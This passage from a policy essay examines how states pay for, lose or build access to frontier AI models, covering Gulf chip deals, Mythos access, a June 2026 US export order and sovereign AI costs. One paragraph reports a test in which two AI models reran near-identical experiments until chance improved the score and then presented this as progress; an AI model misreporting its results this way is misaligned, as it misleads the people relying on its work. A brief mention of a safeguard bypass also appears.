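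OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives more mixed evidence. In October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their performance varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts their success at monitoring training with a 75 per cent failure rate on complex code for inference. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast, but a task of that length is still a small part of a research project.

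Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to challenge the forecasters. He finds that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside the companies, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and a forecast that ignores this will predict automation too early. His comparison is weaker evidence about the multiplier, since short tasks can add up to a large saving if researchers hand over enough of them.

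Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in October, although AI was automating some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been counting partial help that the report did not treat as end-to-end acceleration. The report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

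*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could do AI research entirely on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training technique. The benchmark was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then presented the results as progress. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still failed to match it.

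The test covered a single invention, and a laboratory can work faster without agents that can invent methods alone. A researcher who hands coding and experiment monitoring to agents has more time to think about what to try next. METR's estimate and Epoch's result can therefore both be right. Together they suggest that AI is speeding up human researchers, at least at Anthropic, but is not yet replacing them.

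If this were already leaving followers behind, the gap between open-weight and closed models should be growing, but measurements from 2026 show no clear sign of that. Epoch and Raschka measured general lags of about two to four months. They used different scales, so their figures cannot show a trend, but neither suggests a runaway lead. Developers could still have such a lead in models they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including models that Anthropic had used only internally.

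### Which states have a lead to win

Gaining a few months could let a near rival such as China take the lead. Suppose that reaching some decisive capability first would be worth $1 trillion more to the rival than coming second, and that having the leader's newest model would raise the rival's chance of being first from 20 to 25 per cent. The model would then be worth $50 billion to the rival, at least ten times the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips. These figures are invented, but a small change in the odds is worth a lot when the prize is this large. A model that the leader was still keeping for its own research would be worth the most, since a near rival can't buy it.

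A dependent state has no frontier research to speed up. Its chance of being first is practically zero with or without access, so the prize for being first adds nothing to what it would pay. But it can still lose from a lag. If faster research made the benefits of AI in the trillion-dollar example grow 1.7 times as fast, being three months behind would cost about $4.3 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion. In a contest with a hostile neighbour or a criminal group, the state's advantage depends on how its models compare with its rival's, however far ahead the American laboratories are.

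If Davidson is right about trading blocs, a dependent state should also care more about which bloc it belongs to than about getting each model a few months sooner. Even a member could later be left out. Davidson considers the worry that 51 people out of 100 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, but a small member with little to offer the others has reason to want a firmer guarantee.

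## What states have paid or offered for access

A state that wants a firmer guarantee of access has to offer something in return. So far governments have offered cash, investment in the producer state and its AI companies, sites and electricity for data centres, chips or the equipment to make them, and diplomatic or military support. The headline sum of an investment deal is a poor guide to what the access cost, because the investor, unlike a government that pays cash, still owns an asset such as an American data centre.

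### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made the largest offer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on President Trump's May visit to Abu Dhabi describes a ten-year, $1.4 trillion plan for Emirati investment in the United States. The plan covers AI infrastructure and chips, but also energy, biotechnology and manufacturing. The visit produced another $200 billion of commercial deals, many of which had little to do with AI, including $14.5 billion for Boeing aircraft and $60 billion for oil and gas production.

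The AI agreement that the two governments signed during the visit was more specific. The UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop the diversion of American technology to third countries. In return it got a five-gigawatt data-centre campus and, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a plan to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

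These terms gave the UAE very little control over the chips. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* says the two governments would jointly regulate access to the campus and reserve its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

The UAE got better terms in July 2026 under a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which lets Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. An agency with its own chips can run open-weight models privately or train its own models, but it still lacks the weights of closed models. The list includes two Emirati AI companies, but to keep their status they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The US government also intends to look favourably on applications to export chips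 and servers to the UAE if they involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with a stake in OpenAI. The stake earns MGX a share of any profits but does not by itself give the Emirati government the right to use OpenAI's models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. The UAE therefore obtained easier access partly by giving military support and partly by letting Washington press two of its AI companies to become American.

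It is less clear how much the UAE has invested. The White House reported $35 billion of direct UAE investment in the United States in 2023, while the July 2026 rule puts it at over $1 trillion. Direct investment is unlikely to have grown almost thirtyfold in three years, so the second figure probably includes pledges or other kinds of holdings. The construction schedule is clearer. In *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the UAE Embassy reports that the first 500 megawatts of the campus, a tenth of the total, are due to start running in 2026.

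Saudi Arabia's investment pledges have also grown faster than the deliveries of chips to the country. In May 2025 it promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership* reports that it raised this to nearly $1 trillion in November. Egan counts over $80 billion of AI investment in the May deals, across several agreements between companies. The two governments also announced chip purchases in May, but Middle East Eye reported during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November that the Trump administration still had not issued the export licences.

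The US gave its approval that week. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, then announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, according to The Sun Daily's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* (2025). That figure is a planned maximum, and Humain might deploy fewer.

Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* describes an American policy of easing chip controls only in exchange for investment in the United States. Saudi Arabia's extra pledge of about $400 billion may therefore have been partly payment for chip licences. The crown prince also secured F-35 fighter jets and a civil nuclear agreement on the same visit, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the pledge was for each.

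Gulf states can also offer AI companies the electricity they need without a long wait. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a country that can connect a one-gigawatt site a year sooner would save its tenant about $5 billion. A dependent state with spare electricity could offer that saving without a sovereign wealth fund.

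### Deals for other countries

Most countries can't pledge a trillion dollars, and AI developers have sold them smaller packages. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht sorts the agreements that OpenAI had announced by late 2025 into three types. Stargate UAE, part of the Abu Dhabi campus, has enough chips for almost any use, including training. Stargate UK has the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, reserved for particular public-sector uses. The third type is mainly software, which local partners help adapt to the country.

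OpenAI calls the larger packages "sovereign", but the buyer still depends on the company for maintenance and new models. Leicht points out that a developer benefits from making it hard for buyers to switch, for instance by installing hardware that runs its own models especially well. A buyer that can't easily switch will have less bargaining power later. Leicht gives no contract values, so these deals show what kind of access governments wanted but not how much they spent.

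A US executive order set a deadline of October 2025 for starting a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* lists the tools available, which include loans, guarantees, insurance and help assembling groups of companies. The United States wants revenue for its companies and to win these markets before China can make enough chips to compete. Buyers can therefore also offer a promise to stay away from Chinese technology, and Leicht says that the UAE's deal includes one.

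In 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos, Leicht's main worry was that the customers didn't know what they needed, or even that they should buy. Several governments wanted chips under their own control but had no clear plan for using them. Customers who need the seller to lend them the money and explain why they want the product are probably not desperate for it.

### Governments ask for Mythos

The organisations Anthropic chose to receive Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had to pay little at first. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the launch came with $100 million in usage credits. Permission and computing power were scarce. When Anthropic proposed expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 120, the White House objected that the model might be misused and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve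 more users without slowing service to the US government.

Japan got access through its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama. She met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 12 May, and he told her of plans to grant access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Katayama also raised the matter when Bessent called on the prime minister. On 2 June, three weeks after their meeting, she announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had access. When a reporter asked whether the government had paid anything, she said that it had not, and that it was not involved in any arrangements between private companies, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

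The European Union asked for access and also pointed to its coming enforcement powers. Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it.

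ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the tests began three months after Anthropic had granted access, and that ENISA did not have the latest version, 5.1. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the negotiations partly concerned how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A customer that has to let a foreign company see inside its networks is giving something up for access, even if it pays no money.

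A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and they refused. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model*, which retells a New York Times story, reports that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That is the officials' inference, so it's weak evidence of what the Chinese government would have paid. One would expect a refusal when a near rival asks the leader for a model with military uses.

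On the day of Katayama's announcement, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, provided each met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen of the countries, all friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is named. The list is incomplete, so one or both may have had access, but it suggests that states did not need to pledge huge investments to get early use of the model, and that such pledges may not have been enough to secure it.

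All these customers got hosted access, mostly for defensive work, and none got the weights.

### Smuggled chips

Some buyers will break the law to get AI hardware. Egan writes that smuggling has given China access to advanced chips and eroded the American lead. She also quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying that "money has never been the problem" for his company and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

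The mark-up on a smuggled chip can show how badly a buyer wants it. If a company pays $45,000 for a chip that costs $30,000 where it is legal (both prices are invented), the chip must be worth at least $45,000 to that company, and perhaps far more. But part of the extra $15,000 pays the smuggler for the risk of prison, so the mark-up also depends on how strictly governments enforce the ban. A small mark-up might only mean that smuggling is easy, or that the company could rent the same chips abroad.

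Smuggling is also weak evidence about states, because most of the buyers are firms. A Chinese company might want chips to run a profitable chatbot that its government cares little about. A smuggled chip helps its owner build or run a model independently, which differs from having access to the leader's newest model. Liang's remark does fit the view that a near rival would rather have the means to build a model than a subscription to one.

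### What it would cost to build instead

European politicians renewed their calls for "sovereign AI" after the cut-off of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026). In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious sovereign AI project by the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join, would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

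| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and other payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up at American laboratories | 65 |
| Existing AI companies worth buying | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
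| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and his chip figures could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. For comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States was close to $286 billion in 2025.

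The most such a group would pay for access is roughly what it would cost to build an equally good model itself. Leicht's total for building is $125 billion a year, or about half a per cent of the yearly output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. The imaginary trillion-dollar country's share would be $5 billion a year. That is twice what it lost by being three months behind the frontier, but only a tenth of what it would lose in the fifth year with no AI at all. Building would therefore cost too much as a way to close a short gap. It would be worth the money if the alternative were having no models, but downloading one is far cheaper.

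This ceiling could be too high or too low. A successful project would leave its members owning a valuable company, which makes building cheaper than it looks. But the project could also fail and leave them with data centres and no frontier model, so they might pay more than $500 billion for a guarantee they trusted. A single dependent state has no such ceiling, because it couldn't afford to build a frontier model.

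Leicht raises most of the objections to his own plan. The project needs American chips, and it needs American coding agents until it has a good model of its own, so Washington could stop it by withholding either. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation, or offer one member such a good deal that it leaves. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project also has no clear way to earn the money back, and he thought probably no treasury would happily pay its share.

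The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht does reject the obvious compromise of building a cheaper model that stays a few months behind. He argues that such a model is useless if the United States restricts access to the frontier and the frontier is decisive, and that importing is better if access stays open. This seems too strict, since a model that is a few months behind would still help a government that mainly fears losing its ordinary services. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, suggest that middle powers, meaning wealthy or influential states other than the two producers, compete instead at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. That costs far less, but it depends on somebody continuing to sell them the models.

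### Chips, data centres and the option of China

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that the United States needs middle powers' help to beat China and that they should insist on an assurance of frontier access in return. They could host secure data centres for AI companies, become customers too valuable to lose, and support American foreign policy. They could also invest billions or even trillions in AI companies once these go public, on condition that the companies guarantee access.

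Davidson doubts that these favours are enough, since the United States could accept them and still refuse access later. He therefore wants middle powers to have a believable alternative, and China is the only one he sees. If Washington withheld its models and Beijing offered its own, he thinks middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. Later, he would also want middle powers to demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

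One reader replied that encouraging middle powers to play both sides would lead to chaos, and that the plan was far too likely to backfire. Davidson concedes some of the danger, listing among the drawbacks a greater risk of war, fiercer racing to develop dangerous technology, and weapons such as engineered diseases becoming harder to control. He argues in the plan's favour that a world with several strong democracies would not depend on the American political system staying healthy.

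The reader's worry applies much more to some parts of the plan than to others. A country that hosts a data centre or buys shares threatens nobody. Threatening to supply China with chips is dangerous because Chinese developers lack chips, so carrying out the threat would help China catch up and give both leaders a reason to race harder. Washington might also punish an ally just for preparing to supply them. A middle power can already use Chinese AI without selling China anything, by downloading open-weight models that are only a few months behind the frontier, and this milder alternative gives it some bargaining power.

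Leicht would instead use the same supply chains to protect the joint project's access to chips. If the United States tried to stop chip sales to the project, the project's members would hold back the machines, materials and perhaps memory chips that American AI depends on. He expects Nvidia, which needs those supplies, to lobby on the members' behalf. A coalition that used its influence to protect its own project would have less left to demand access to American models, and Leicht accepts this as part of the gamble.

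### How heavily states have paid

The UAE's promise to match its campus with data centres in America is the most concrete large obligation. Leicht's figures imply about $50 billion for each gigawatt, including chips, so matching all five gigawatts would take some $250 billion and the first 500 megawatts about $25 billion. But the UAE would own what it built and earn interest on what it lent. If we guess that this money would earn two percentage points a year less than it could elsewhere, the full commitment would cost the UAE $5 billion a year, or around 1 per cent of its economy. It would cost nothing if the American data centres earned at least as much as the UAE's other options.

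The UAE's military support was very valuable to Washington, but the UAE had its own dispute with Iran and might have given much of that support anyway. The pressure on two of its AI companies to become American looks more like a sacrifice, since a government that wanted independence would have kept them Emirati.

Governments have put a great deal of capital and diplomatic effort into access but have not clearly given up much for it. They may still value it highly. Japan's government paid nothing for Mythos because nobody asked it to, and it might have paid billions. An expensive choice that only access could justify would be better evidence of how much a government values access. The joint frontier project would be such a choice, but in June 2026, a week after the cut-off, Leicht did not expect any treasury to make it.

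## Why access that is bought can be taken away

On 2 June 2026, Japan's finance minister announced that her government had access to Mythos. Ten days later, the US government barred foreigners everywhere from using the newest version of the model. That order is the best evidence so far for the second premise, that lawful access to frontier models is limited or can be withdrawn by someone else.

### Why a promise of access is hard to trust

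A seller has a commitment problem when it may later have a reason to break a promise and nobody can make it keep its word. A buyer of hosted access has to trust both the company and the company's government. The company can sign a contract that makes it pay damages if it chooses to stop the service, but it can't refuse its own government's order to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers' plans for a failed supplier had not covered the risk that the law would require a working supplier to stop. A government could promise never to give such an order, but customers could do little to enforce the promise, and a later government could drop it.

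A sensible buyer therefore pays less for access that can be cut off. The imaginary trillion-dollar country would gain $2.5 billion a year from having the newest models instead of open-weight ones three months behind. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a cut-off each year, and that each cut-off costs $1 billion in disruption as ministries and companies rush to switch models. If a cut-off lasts 18 days, the expected loss is about $225 million a year, $200 million of it from the disruption, and the country would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year for access. If a cut-off lasts a year, the expected loss is $700 million, and the country would pay at most $1.8 billion. The country would pay up to the expected loss to remove the risk, either through a guarantee it fully believed or by having an equally good model that it could keep.

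These calculations assume that cut-offs come at random, but they are more likely during a war or a quarrel with the producer state, which may be when the buyer most needs the model. A government that plans for such times will discount the value of access more heavily. It may refuse to build anything vital on a foreign model, however cheap the model is.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence.

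At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

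The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company later tested several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily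 get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions could now have access to the model. OpenAI released a new model the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

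A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. On 30 June only American organisations had Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government.

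The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calling the order a "massive wake-up call". Gomez sells an alternative to American models, so he stood to gain from the alarm, but Rieger found that other Canadian commentators also wanted guaranteed access.

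Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagreed with the most alarmed Europeans. He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, even if it was misguided. The facts mostly support him. Washington is not known to have demanded anything from a foreign government, and it lifted the order once Anthropic had changed its filter. A customer loses the service whatever the motive, but a cut-off over safety is likely to end sooner than one over trade, because a company can fix a safety problem in weeks while a trade dispute can go on for years.

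The episode did little lasting damage, partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Some businesses had already built it into their work and had to stop mid-task, but few can have depended on it heavily. Withdrawing a model that a country's hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more damage.

The shutdown also hurt American customers, which gave Washington a reason to end it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could have kept the models and the government would have been under less pressure at home. As providers learn to check who their customers are, a cut-off aimed at one country will become easier to impose and maintain.

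### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick's letter imposed an "is informed" licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter. With an "is informed" letter, it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, starting immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

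Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of that regulation odd, since the letter covered people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

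The main dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and its use. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they don't leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees.

The law might also cover some of the answers. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so an answer containing working attack code could count. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not stopping someone in Lisbon from translating a letter. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

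The government could also argue that letting customers use the model gives the technology away, because a customer who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover the source code and not the runnable version. BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it.

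BIS's earlier advice weakens the government's case further. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that the industry took to mean that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws just to settle a doubt.

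The critics seem to have the better legal argument, but it gave foreign users little protection, because an order can shut off a model within hours, long before a court decides whether it was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

### The rules before June and since

The United States first tried to control models through a published rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open-weight models. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold for models as 10²⁶ computational operations in training. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that in about twelve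 days at full speed.

The framework also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and the rest faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Some allies objected to being in the capped group. None of these rules restricted hosted access, so a customer in a capped country could still send questions to a model in Virginia.

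Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework's main provisions, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the framework. The department had only stopped enforcing the rule, though people often date the rescission to that day. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

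The November rule added a licence requirement for exporting advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Because the rule applies to shipping the chips, BIS does not have to prove that using a computer remotely is an export.

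BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own chips to avoid relying on a foreign provider may therefore need a US licence to get them.

As of December 2026, BIS no longer has a special category for model weights, and the November rule does not restrict foreigners' use of a model. Commerce can still try to restrict either by letter. The June executive order on early government access to new models set up only a voluntary framework, according to Compliance Week. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in Congress at the end of June. CFR, an American think tank, says the government improvises with export controls because there is no comprehensive federal AI law.

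This leaves foreign buyers with less information than they had in January 2025, when a government could look up which group its country belonged to. But the administration abandoned those groups after four months, so they would have been a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

Buying from China would not remove the risk. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies, some related to large models, to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission, with comments open until 15 November. Companies already have to register before they sell or license these technologies abroad. In an accompanying interview, a ministry spokesperson (2026) said that serving foreign users through an app or API would not count as exporting a model. Installing a restricted model abroad would count, but companies that used their own cloud there or published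 their technology openly could get automatic approval.

The Chinese draft therefore treats customers who use hosted access more generously than Lutnick's letter does. It is stricter with a state that wants to install a restricted model in its own data centre, the arrangement that would leave the state least dependent on Beijing.

### Limits set by the developers

Access to the newest models is also narrowing without any government order. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in much the same way. Developers do this so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Leicht expects future models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and only months later to everyone else.

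Leicht also thinks developers will restrict access to stop competitors from copying their models, since a company can't recover its research costs if a rival catches up within six months. Developers also have limited computing power. Microsoft could sell one more copy of Windows at almost no cost, but each new customer of a frontier model uses chips that another customer wants. Leicht argues that the newest abilities have been getting more expensive even as older ones get cheaper, so a foreign buyer can't count on money alone to get access.

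The release of Fable 5 only partly fits his forecast. The public got it the same day that trusted partners got Mythos 5, not months later. But Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters so broad that they also blocked many harmless cybersecurity requests, and since the June dispute it has sent blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. A novelist in Nairobi could use the newest model for everything she needed, but a Kenyan agency looking for unknown flaws in government software would often get the older one, even though the newest model is most valuable for that kind of work.

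As a remedy, Leicht proposes that countries offer AI companies cheap electricity for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive, useless building. That threat would restrain Washington only if the company lobbied hard and successfully. Anthropic's hundreds of millions of users did not prevent the June order, though their loss may have helped to shorten it.

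### Why a producer state wants to keep the power

The best argument for allowing withdrawal is that nobody can find every danger before releasing a model. If a model turns out to help attackers in a way its developer missed, the government can stop the harm only if it or the developer can still switch the model off. Tech Policy Press reports that American officials acted partly because they suspected entities in China could use advanced American models to attack critical US infrastructure.

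Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how the government had done so. It wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have this blocking power, along with protection against political favouritism, days before Lutnick's letter arrived.

The power to withdraw a model can also make a government more willing to share it. Washington might well have refused to give Japan access to Mythos if it had been required to promise never to interrupt that access. A buyer that insists on an unbreakable guarantee may therefore get an older model or none.

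Foreign governments have more reason to fear that Washington will use its power over access as a bargaining tool. After the administration dropped the Diffusion Framework, Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that new AI restrictions might give it leverage in trade negotiations. Leicht expects the same, because the Trump administration has already threatened to withhold intelligence to break deadlocks over trade. Threats to cut off AI access work only while other countries depend on American models, and each threat gives those countries a reason to reduce their dependence. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that they may turn to Chinese AI instead.

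A producer state could publish its grounds for withdrawing a model and apply them equally to its own citizens. It could still withdraw models for safety reasons and would lose little security, but it would give up most of its leverage over buyers. Reluctance to lose that bargaining tool may be why no producer state has offered this.

### What Europe did about GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored its Soviet-era system, GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a service everyone needs, even its friends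 will build copies, because they never fully believe its assurances.

Galileo is better evidence of how much governments value secure access than any of the AI deals so far. GPS was free and run by the United States, Europe's closest ally. Europe had other reasons to build Galileo, such as creating work for its space industry, but it would have had much less reason to pay for its own system if it had fully trusted GPS.

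But building a frontier model is much harder than building Galileo. A navigation signal does much the same job from one year to the next, so Europe could wait until December 2016 for Galileo to start offering services. An AI project that slow would produce a model many generations out of date. A frontier project would also cost far more than Galileo, if Leicht is right that a joint one would need about $500 billion over four years.

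The comparison also can't show whether a state that distrusts its supplier would rather build than steal, because nobody could steal GPS. A government that stole the plans for a satellite would still have to build and launch a fleet of them, whereas it could run a stolen model right away on any large enough set of chips.

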